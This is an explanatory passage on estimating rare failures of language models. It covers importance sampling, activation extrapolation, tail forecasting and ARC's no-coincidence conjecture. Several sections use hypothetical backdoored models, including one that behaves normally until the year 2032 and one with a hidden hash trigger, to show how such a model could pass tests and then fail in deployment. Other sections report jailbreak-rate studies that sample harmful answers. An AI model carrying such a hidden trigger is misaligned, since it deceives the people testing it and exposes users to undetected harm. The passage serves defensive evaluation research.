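The guarantees for cumulant propagation require random weights and Gaussian inputs. A language model has trained weights and takes text as input, so its developers estimate failure rates mainly by running it on test prompts. This can miss failures that are rare per prompt but numerous in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

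### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we test it on N inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. It passes every test with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN),

which falls to 5% when pN is ln 20, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/N, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. In this sense, N clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N.

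A million runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. The bound holds for any model, regardless of its internals, provided the test inputs come from the deployment distribution. OpenAI has tried to approximate this condition by simulating deployment conversations. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

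### When deployment differs from testing

Let D be the test distribution and D′ the deployment distribution, and suppose that no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D. This is the domination condition in Levin's reductions. It also holds for sets of inputs, so the model's failure rate under D′ is at most K times its rate under D. If the model completes N test runs without a failure, its failure rate in deployment is therefore at most 3K/N, with 95% confidence. For example, with a million such runs and K = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%.

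K can be large even if the two distributions look alike, because small differences multiply over a long text. If each of the 500 words in a prompt is 1% more likely in deployment, given the words before it, the whole prompt is about 145 times as likely. If each word is 3% more likely, the factor is about 2.6 million, so a million clean runs give no useful bound.

No finite K exists if deployment contains inputs that testing never produces. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that infers the current year from its input and behaves normally unless the year is 2032. Such a model could pass any number of tests today and then fail on every input in 2032. We can still choose some K and bound the failure rate by 3K/N plus the share of deployment inputs that are more than K times as likely in deployment as in testing. If that share is 2%, the bound in the earlier example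 rises from 0.3% to 2.3%, but in 2032 the share might be 100%.

A large K is tolerable if the failure rate under the test distribution is small enough. If K is a million, keeping the deployment failure rate below 1% requires a test failure rate below one in a hundred million, and showing that the test rate is this low takes about 300 million runs without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate probabilities far smaller than the number of test runs would normally allow.

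### Rare tokens in small transformers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the probability that a particular token, such as "tree", gets the highest logit when the input is random. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers.

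Each of the eight input distributions draws its tokens independently, for example from hexadecimal strings, Python code or Spanish text. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target.

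### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution Q, called the proposal, that makes the rare event more common. To correct for the change, it multiplies each occurrence by D(x)/Q(x). This works because

Pr[x is in B, for x drawn from D] = Σ D(x) = Σ Q(x)·(D(x)/Q(x)),

where B is the set of inputs that produce the rare event, and both sums run over all x in B.

Suppose a prompt consists of six random digits, and the model fails only on 000000, which has a probability of one in a million. The proposal chooses 0 with probability 1/2 and every other digit with probability 1/18. The prompt 000000 then appears on average once in 64 runs, and each appearance counts as (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a failure. In 6,400 runs it appears about 100 times, give or take 10, so the estimate is one in a million with an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million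 runs to be as accurate.

Suppose the model also fails on 777777, so the true rate is two in a million. The proposal produces that prompt only once in 34 million runs, so an experiment of 6,400 runs will almost certainly miss it and estimate half the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because about one experiment in 5,300 includes 777777 and gives an estimate of about 0.5%, which is high enough to offset the usual underestimates. But a typical experiment gives no sign that it has missed a failure.

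Importance sampling therefore relies on the proposal covering every important way the model fails. Wu and Hilton built proposals from gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the target's logit. One method treats each position separately and makes tokens that should raise the logit more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing tokens in ways that tend to raise the logit.

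Such a search may get no guidance if the trigger is concealed. For example, a model could compute a cryptographic hash of its input and fail only if the hash begins with 80 zeros. Changing an input doesn't reveal whether it is getting closer to a failing one, and finding a failing input amounts to inverting a one-way function. Yet we can easily estimate the probability of failure as 2⁻⁸⁰, because the hash of a random input behaves like a string of random bits.

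### Activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton's other approach uses the activations in the model's last layer, from which the model computes the logits. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit. If that difference has a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4, it must be five standard deviations above its mean to reach zero, where the target has the highest logit. Under the fitted Gaussian, this has a probability of about three in ten million. The estimate assumes that the distribution's tail has the same shape as its middle, but Hilton reports that the shapes often differed.

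Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) replaces this assumption with a weaker one. It splits each observed activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a part perpendicular to it, in coordinates chosen to make the two parts uncorrelated. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs yield 10 billion artificial activation vectors. A sorting method counts how many of these vectors produce the target token without listing all 10 billion.

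For example, suppose the model outputs the target only if both parts take values that each occur once in 10,000 inputs. The 100,000 runs contain about ten examples of each value but almost certainly no input with both. About 100 of the 10 billion combinations have both, so the estimated probability is one in 100 million.

This is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. All the parts also come from ordinary inputs, so if the year 2032 would produce activations in which either part is unlike anything in the sample, none of the combinations will resemble those activations.

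### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7, since an underestimate can hide a danger. By this measure importance sampling won, QLD came next, and both did better than always guessing the best constant. Adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, where tokens interact more.

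The result depends partly on how Wu and Hilton treated estimates of zero, for which the score is infinite. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in a real application. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest tokens.

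Parulekar and Liu proposed a new method and a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, so it did better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens, because at a probability of one in a billion, the "true" value comes from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs and has a standard error of about 48%.

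### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu's method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts from random activation vectors and keeps those in which the target's logit comes closest to being the largest. It then copies these vectors, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the level already reached, and repeats the process at a higher level. If it keeps a tenth of the vectors at each of six steps, the estimate is one in a million.

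The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs, so the method assumes the distribution stays accurate far into its tail. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The method may also reach activations that no actual text produces.

Eshra and colleagues apply the same idea to whole prompts and need no access to the model's weights. They turn a random Gaussian vector into a prompt by choosing the nearest tokens in another model's internal representation, and move step by step towards prompts that cause longer or more repetitive answers. With as few as 200 runs, they estimate the probability of severe cases, including overlong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues caution against reading these probabilities as rates in deployment, because they apply only to the artificial prompt distribution.

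Splitting requires severity to increase gradually, so that a prompt with a somewhat worse answer is a useful step towards one with a very bad answer. A model with a concealed trigger can give equally normal answers to every prompt that does not contain the trigger, in which case the intermediate levels do not guide the search towards it.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model usually chooses its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it gives them, so it can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

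Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with fewer runs. They sample answers from a copy of the model, adding a vector to its activations to make refusals less likely. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy.

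The proposal must be able to produce every answer that the original model can, which Angell and colleagues ensure by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities. In practice, it must also produce the important harmful answers often enough for them to appear in the sample. A vector that weakens ordinary refusals may not bring out behaviour that a hidden trigger controls. An accurate estimate for one prompt is also of little use for predicting others. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one request harmfully was five in a trillion, but it rose to 0.15% after a harmless-looking rewording. The comparison runs used 10,000 answers, far too few to check the smaller figure.

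Other methods direct the search while the model is writing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but devote more runs to partial answers whose internal activations suggest that failure is likely. The ideal guide would be the exact probability that a partial answer ends in failure, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this is, before the first token, the probability we want to estimate. Any practical guide is therefore an approximation, and it would miss a trigger that leaves no sign in the partial answer.

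A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, instead changes the model gradually until failures become common, measures their rate there and extrapolates back to the original. This relies on the logarithm of the failure rate varying linearly with the size of the change. According to the post, this relation is only empirical and may not hold elsewhere. It could fail, for example, if a trigger's effect does not change gradually with the model.

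### Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce a given bad answer. For each test prompt, they find the probability p that the model produces that answer. This probability is informative even if the answer never appears. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among n prompts.

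Suppose one test prompt in 100 has p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time prompts become ten times rarer. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 has p of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 has p of at least 10⁻¹. We could then predict from a test of only 1,000 prompts that the worst of 100,000 prompts succeeds about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the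 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where its average error was 0.05 on a probability between 0 and 1. In all the experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while going from a million tests to ten billion uses would be a factor of 10,000. Test and deployment prompts also came from the same distribution.

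Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the observed scores and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will produce the highest scores in deployment. When they took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

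If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up a fraction ε of the distribution, the probability that m test prompts all miss it is about e^(−mε). In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, ε was 0.32%. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of missing the dangerous kind, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of including it. A concealed trigger is an extreme case because the scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

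Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model so that its highest scores fall on the forecast line. In their experiment, this training reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new sets of prompts. But the training sets contained the dangerous kind of prompt, and developers could not deliberately include such prompts for a trigger they don't know about.

### Looking for a trigger without firing it

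Hilton suggests making the test distribution much wider. A model triggered by signs of the year 2032 might detect that a newspaper article is fake because the article names an implausible president. Developers don't know which name would be convincing, but they can choose it at random, along with other details. Some of the resulting prompts may activate the trigger, even if nobody knows which ones.

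Suppose the trigger depends on three details, and a random choice for each is convincing one time in 1,000. The trigger then fires on about one prompt in a billion. The wider distribution makes K finite, but K could be about a billion if every prompt in 2032 has all three details. To keep the deployment failure rate below 1%, developers would need to show that the failure rate under the wider distribution is below one in 100 billion, which would take about 300 billion runs without a failure.

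An estimator that reads the weights might estimate such a rare probability with far fewer runs. In Hilton's example, it would find three units that each detect one detail and determine from the later weights that the model fails if all three are active. About 100,000 runs are enough to estimate how often each unit is active, and multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion, even if no prompt in those runs causes the failure. This multiplication assumes that the units are active independently, so the estimator would also have to check the weights for reasons why they might not be. QLD does not work this way, since it examines only the last layer.

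## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator that reads the weights can detect a rare failure only if the weights contain some sign of why it happens, like the three units in Hilton's example. A network might behave in a very unlikely way with nothing in its structure to explain it. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this ever happens, and has formalized a version of that belief as a conjecture about circuits.

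### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why people are confident about some unproved statements. For example, nearly all mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, there ought to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one. Gowers proposed the general principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from this idea.

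A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Of the odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group stays ahead most of the time as the limit grows. Roughly speaking, this is because the odd primes and their squares together split evenly between the two remainders, and the squares all leave a remainder of 1. The known proof relies on assumptions stronger than the Riemann hypothesis, but the heuristic argument is enough to make the lead unsurprising.

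### The conjecture

A gate is reversible if it maps different inputs to different outputs. A circuit of such gates permutes the strings it acts on. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

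- for every C with property P, V accepts (C, π) for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V does not accept (C, π) for any π.

A circuit that negates every bit has property P, because an input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n ones. The advice could identify the NOT gates on the last n bits, and V could check that they are there. For other circuits, the advice might describe a much less obvious pattern. The Alignment Research Center expects that the advice never needs to be much longer than the description of the circuit.

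V may accept circuits without the property, provided they include at most 1% of random circuits, so the advice does not have to prove that P holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. For each setting of the first n bits, 2ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. If the scrambling does not depend on the first n bits, P therefore holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it may be unable to tell them from the rest. It can accept all of them, because a random circuit almost never leaves n bits unchanged.

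The Center suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three bits, with every bit entering exactly one gate per layer, and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight three-bit strings. The choice of gates matters because the conjecture would be trivially true for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips one bit if two others are both 1. A circuit made only of these gates maps the all-zeros string to itself, so it never has property P, and a verifier that rejects everything would suffice.

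### How unlikely the property is

If C were a truly random permutation, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of violations of P is therefore 2ⁿ, and the probability of none is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs and 1,024 expected violations. P then holds with probability about e^(−1024), or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

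We have to compare this probability with the number of circuits. The suggested distribution contains about 2^21,000 circuits for n = 10, so many of them could have the property by luck. For n = 20, it contains about 2^186,000 circuits, but the probability falls to e^(−1,048,576), or about 2^(−1,510,000), so we would not expect even one circuit to have the property by luck. Yet the circuit that negates every bit has it, and so do many others. The conjecture is that, for large n, all such circuits have a structure that a short string can indicate.

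Random reversible circuits are not truly random permutations, but if they are large enough, their outputs on different inputs are similarly close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) cite this theorem of Gay and colleagues in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Near-independence of pairs is enough to make P rare, because the number of violations then has a mean of 2ⁿ and a variance of about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number is zero with probability at most about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10 this bound is one in 1,024, which is far weaker than e^(−1024) but well below 1%.

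### Why simpler versions failed

The Center first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property of returning 1 on every input. That version had two defects. Random circuits of this kind do not behave like random functions. If two inputs produce the same values throughout one layer, they also do so in every later layer, so differences between inputs can only be lost with depth. Most deep random circuits therefore compute a constant function, so it is not a coincidence when one returns 1 on every input.

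The second defect would remain even if random circuits did behave like random functions. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if it returned 1 every time. This test accepts every circuit that always returns 1, and accepts a random function only about once in a million tries. The test would make the conjecture true without explaining why any circuit always returns 1.

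The next attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. A random function outputs all zeros on about a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs, so for n = 100 a verifier would need about 10³⁰ runs to see that output. This change fixed the second defect but not the first, since deep random circuits still lose the differences between their inputs. Reversible circuits fix both, because they compute permutations, which never map two inputs to the same output.

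Researchers at the Center also studied the corresponding statement for triangle counts in graphs, which turned out to be true but uninteresting. Suppose a graph has three groups of 10,000 vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability 1%. It will have about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. If each vertex has a normal-looking number of edges, such an excess means that the matrix of edges between two of the groups stretches some vector much more than a random matrix would. That vector can serve as the advice, and a verifier can check it in time proportional to the number of edges. Unlike circuits, which can encode any computation, graphs can have excess triangles for only a few kinds of reason.

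### Why deciding P is coNP-hard

A single input that violates P proves that the property fails, so deciding whether P holds is a problem in coNP. It is also coNP-hard. Let F be a formula in n variables, and let C′ be the circuit that acts on three n-bit strings x, y and z as follows:

- if F(x) = 1, it leaves (x, y, z) unchanged;
- if F(x) = 0, it negates every bit of z.

C′ is reversible, since applying it twice restores the input. It can use bits of y as scratch space for evaluating F, as long as it restores them afterwards.

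When z is all zeros and F(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If F(x) = 0 instead, the output ends in n ones. P(C′) therefore holds exactly when F(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when F is unsatisfiable. The footnote in the Center's post has "satisfiable" here by mistake, but its conclusion is correct because deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proved a similar result about deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation.

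If the second condition required V to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the advice, then accepted advice would be a short proof that the circuit has the property. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs too, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, some verifier accepts exactly the circuits with property P. Since the property is rare, that verifier also satisfies the original conjecture. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP.

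### The conjecture as a claim about heuristics

In average-case complexity terms, the conjecture is that there is an errorless heuristic for detecting that P fails. If V rejects C with every advice string, then P certainly fails, and this happens for 99% of random circuits. For the other 1%, the heuristic outputs "don't know". The heuristic is co-nondeterministic, meaning that it depends on V's result for every possible advice string, and no known efficient algorithm can check them all.

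For sparse random 3-SAT, an errorless heuristic gives a verifier that needs no advice. With one clause per variable, unsatisfiability is rare and plays the role of P. The verifier runs the deletion rule described earlier, which repeatedly removes clauses containing a variable that appears with only one sign, and accepts if any clauses remain. It accepts every unsatisfiable formula, because any formula the rule empties is satisfiable, and it rejects nearly all random formulas of this density. The conjecture allows advice because nobody knows a comparable rule for reversible circuits.

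We can derive a more general connection from the definitions, although it is not a theorem from the literature on the conjecture. Suppose that every problem in DistNP has an errorless heuristic scheme, and that at most 0.5% of random circuits have property P. Deciding whether P fails is an NP problem, and the suggested distribution over circuits is computable, so the two form a problem in DistNP. V can then ignore its advice, run the scheme with a failure rate of 0.5%, and accept unless the scheme outputs that P fails.

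If C has property P, the scheme cannot answer that P fails, because it is never wrong. V therefore accepts C. For a random circuit, V accepts only if P holds or the scheme answers "don't know", and the total probability of these is at most

0.5% + 0.5% = 1%.

The conjecture is then true. So if it is false, either random circuits have property P fairly often or some problem in DistNP has no errorless heuristic scheme. The theorem on near-independence rules out the first case for large circuits, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP is hard on average in this sense. The conjecture could still be true if NP is hard on average, because V can use advice that no efficient algorithm could find.

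### Reducing the one percent

The 99% figure is arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), a forum post, gives a method for raising it under an additional assumption. A circuit is a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. Recognizing false positives is in NP, because the advice and an input that violates P together form a short proof. Deciding whether P fails is NP-complete, so there is a reduction f such that C is a false positive exactly when P fails for f(C).

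The new verifier receives two advice strings and accepts C only if V accepts C with the first and f(C) with the second. If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has property P, and V accepts both circuits with suitable advice. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks the property, and V may reject f(C).

This assumes that V rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction of the false positives in this round and every later one. If the fraction is 10%, then 44 rounds reduce the false positives from 1% of random circuits to about 0.01%. But if each reduction squares the size of the circuit, 44 rounds also multiply the exponent in the running time by about 18 trillion, so the running time is still polynomial, but only in the formal sense.

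The assumption is also doubtful. V has to reject typical random circuits, but reductions tend to produce highly structured ones, such as C′ above, and the conjecture allows V to accept nearly all of these structured circuits. The post suggests that a reduction that goes through satisfiability might remove whatever structure made C a false positive, but it would also introduce new structure.

Neyman, who wrote the Center's post, expects that a verifier can reduce the false positives to any fraction ε, though its running time may be exponential in 1/ε. If the running time grew only with log(1/ε), the verifier could eliminate false positives. For n = 20, we could set ε below 2^(−186,000), which is less than one circuit's share of the distribution. The verifier would still run in polynomial time, because log(1/ε) would be polynomial in n. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP,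 which Neyman considers unlikely to have an easy proof.

### Wide random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson proposed replacing reversible circuits with neural networks, which are closer to the systems the conjecture is meant to help us understand. They had to find random networks that behave like random functions. For any two fixed inputs, the outputs should be nearly independent over the random choice of network.

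ReLU networks do not meet this requirement. Suppose two inputs are perpendicular and have the same length. In a very wide network, the values they produce at a first-layer unit are uncorrelated. ReLU returns only non-negative numbers, so both inputs produce outputs with a positive mean, and the correlation at the next layer is 1/π, or about 0.32. Over the following layers it rises to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68, approaching 1 with depth. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output on all inputs of the same length, much as a deep random circuit of ordinary gates computes a constant.

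Dunbar and Aaronson determined which activation functions avoid this. Let σ be the activation function and z a standard Gaussian, and choose the variance of the weights so that signals keep the same size from layer to layer. If the correlation at one layer is k, then in the limit of infinite width the correlation at the next layer is

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …)/E[σ(z)²],

where a₀, a₁, a₂, … are the coefficients of σ in the Hermite polynomials used for cumulant propagation. The coefficient a₀ is the mean E[σ(z)]. If it is not zero, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. If it is zero and σ is nonlinear, the correlation shrinks towards zero exponentially fast with depth, unless the two inputs are multiples of each other.

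Tanh has a mean of zero, and subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its mean zero too. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and small correlations shrink by about 27% per layer.

At finite width n, the theorem leaves errors of order 1/n, so networks might need to be exponentially wide to make the dependence between outputs exponentially small. Reversible circuits achieve this with polynomial size. The theorem also applies to a fixed set of inputs as the width grows, while a rare property of the whole network involves exponentially many inputs.

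Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The property that is meant to be rare is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries 1 and −1 makes every output negative. A count like the earlier one suggests that it is not rare. Each output is negative with probability 1/2, so a given input makes all n negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs behave as if independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, and a verifier that must accept all of these cannot reject 99% of random networks.

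The statement is easy to repair by restricting the property to the first n/2 outputs. The expected number of violations then rises to 2^(n/2), or 1,024 for n = 20, so having none is again a remarkable coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

### Doubts and replies

According to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists think the Center's conjecture is false, partly because it resembles NP = coNP, which few of them believe. The Center does not believe NP = coNP either, but considers the difference between 99% and 100% crucial. A verifier would have to settle the hardest cases to reject every circuit without property P, but to reject 99% of random circuits it needs only to recognize that they look random. It can accept any circuit that looks suspicious, such as one whose mix of gates is far from the expected proportions.

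Critics also object that some mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than a full check. A simple program may run for a very long time before stopping, and some theorems have no short proofs in a given formal system. The Center replies that such facts are often unsurprising. If 1,000 statements can be written in ten bits and each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and none of them needs an explanation. Property P is so improbable that no large circuit should have it by chance. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that circuits behave like independent random draws unless they have structure that can be described, which is close to what the conjecture is meant to establish.

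A more direct test is to draw a circuit at random from those that have property P and look for the reason it has P. Neyman reports that in the Center's experiments with small circuits, the structure responsible for P was immediately obvious. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because a small circuit has room for only a few simple patterns, while a large one could contain a long computation whose result happens to avoid every violation of P.

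Cryptography raises a different doubt. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes an experimental approach that adds junk gates to a reversible circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with others that have the same effect. If someone started with the circuit that negates every bit and made a million such replacements, the result would still have property P, but its structure might be invisible.

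This does not refute the conjecture, which only requires the advice to exist. A list of the replacements is short enough to serve as advice, and a verifier could use it to undo them one by one and recognize the original circuit. Obfuscation may make it infeasible to find that list from the finished circuit, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the advice.

The conjecture may be true for an unsatisfying reason. A clever test based on sampling might meet both conditions, as it did for the first version, or V might accept advice that can't naturally be read as an explanation. The Center thinks this is more likely than the conjecture being false for reasons unrelated to explanations. In the 2026 overview, a researcher there also acknowledged that the Center does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. The researcher called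 continued failure to find such a case a potential "huge red flag".

### Whether anyone has settled it

The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026. The counterexample that an OpenAI model found for Hilton and colleagues disproves a different conjecture, about cumulative squared error. A refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would be hard to overlook, since it would also prove P ≠ NP.

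A refutation of the conjecture would have to show that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying circuits that provably have property P. Exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they have P but no acceptable advice would not work, because the verifier could be a proof checker that takes the proof that a circuit has P as its advice.

Another possible obstacle to a proof is that the conjecture, if true, may be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. The Alignment Research Center suspects that it is, because those axioms may not rule out that some large circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work, and have good reasons to trust it, without being able to prove that it accepts every circuit it should.

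## Trained networks and the matching sampling principle

Cumulant propagation is accurate on wide networks with random weights because their high-order cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects its methods will need changes before they work on trained networks.

Suppose 19 units in a layer return independent random bits, and a twentieth returns the XOR of the other 19. Any 19 of these 20 bits are independent, so every cumulant involving fewer than 20 different units is the same as for 20 independent bits. If later layers compute the XOR of all 20, they always return 0. A method that tracks only low-order cumulants cannot distinguish this case from 20 independent bits, for which the average would be 1/2. At width 256, a table of all 20th-order cumulants would have about 10⁴⁸ entries. But 160 bits are enough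 to identify the 20 relevant units, so short advice could specify which cumulant the estimator should track.

Random weights practically never produce such an arrangement, but training may do so if the arrangement reduces the error on the training data. A small mean error over random networks therefore does little to rule out large errors on trained ones. If an estimator fails on one random network in a billion, a search through several billion networks can find a failure, and gradient descent reaches weights that no random search would find. An estimator designed for random weights may therefore do as badly on a trained network as it does in the worst case.

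### A first statement of the principle

The matching sampling principle of Neyman and colleagues therefore covers every setting of the weights and lets the estimator use advice. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ that takes n random bits x as input, and let |θ| be the size of the weights. In its first version, the principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an advice string π of length O(|θ|) with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

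- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time one run of the network takes;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The time and error bounds are those of Monte Carlo sampling with 1/ε² runs. For ε = 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs, and its error may be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. The same estimator must work for all weights. The advice may depend on the weights but not on ε.

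This version has a loophole, because the advice can contain the answer. If the network outputs 0 or 1, its average is a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, so n + 1 bits are enough to write it down exactly. G can then copy the number from the advice without analysing the network.

### Adding a random context

Neyman and colleagues close the loophole by giving the network a second input c, the context. For a language model, c could be the beginning of a prompt and x the rest. The estimator receives c, but the advice must be fixed before c is drawn. The condition on the error becomes

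E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, far too many to list in the advice. The advice therefore has to contain information about the network that helps estimate most of them.

The repaired principle is worst-case over the weights θ and average-case over the contexts c, while the random input x is part of the quantity to estimate. Requiring it to be worst-case over c as well would be unreasonable, because the network might run c as a program on x, and the estimator would then have to analyse an arbitrary program with advice that cannot depend on that program. Estimating random networks is the special case in which θ is empty and c contains the network's weights, so no advice is necessary.

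The principle also applies to cleverer sampling methods. If S is an unbiased method that estimates a network's average using coin flips r, we can treat S itself as a network whose random input is r. For ε = 1, the principle then implies that there is a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as S and has squared error at most the variance of S. This would cover the evenly spread directions that did well in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, provided one rotates them at random. The argument has a small gap, because the principle allows a different estimator for each method S.

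### A circuit with ten relevant inputs

Neyman and colleagues use a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits to show why a mechanistic estimator might match sampling. A simple gate-by-gate calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin flips, the average would typically be within 2⁻⁵¹ of 1/2, so the difference must have a cause.

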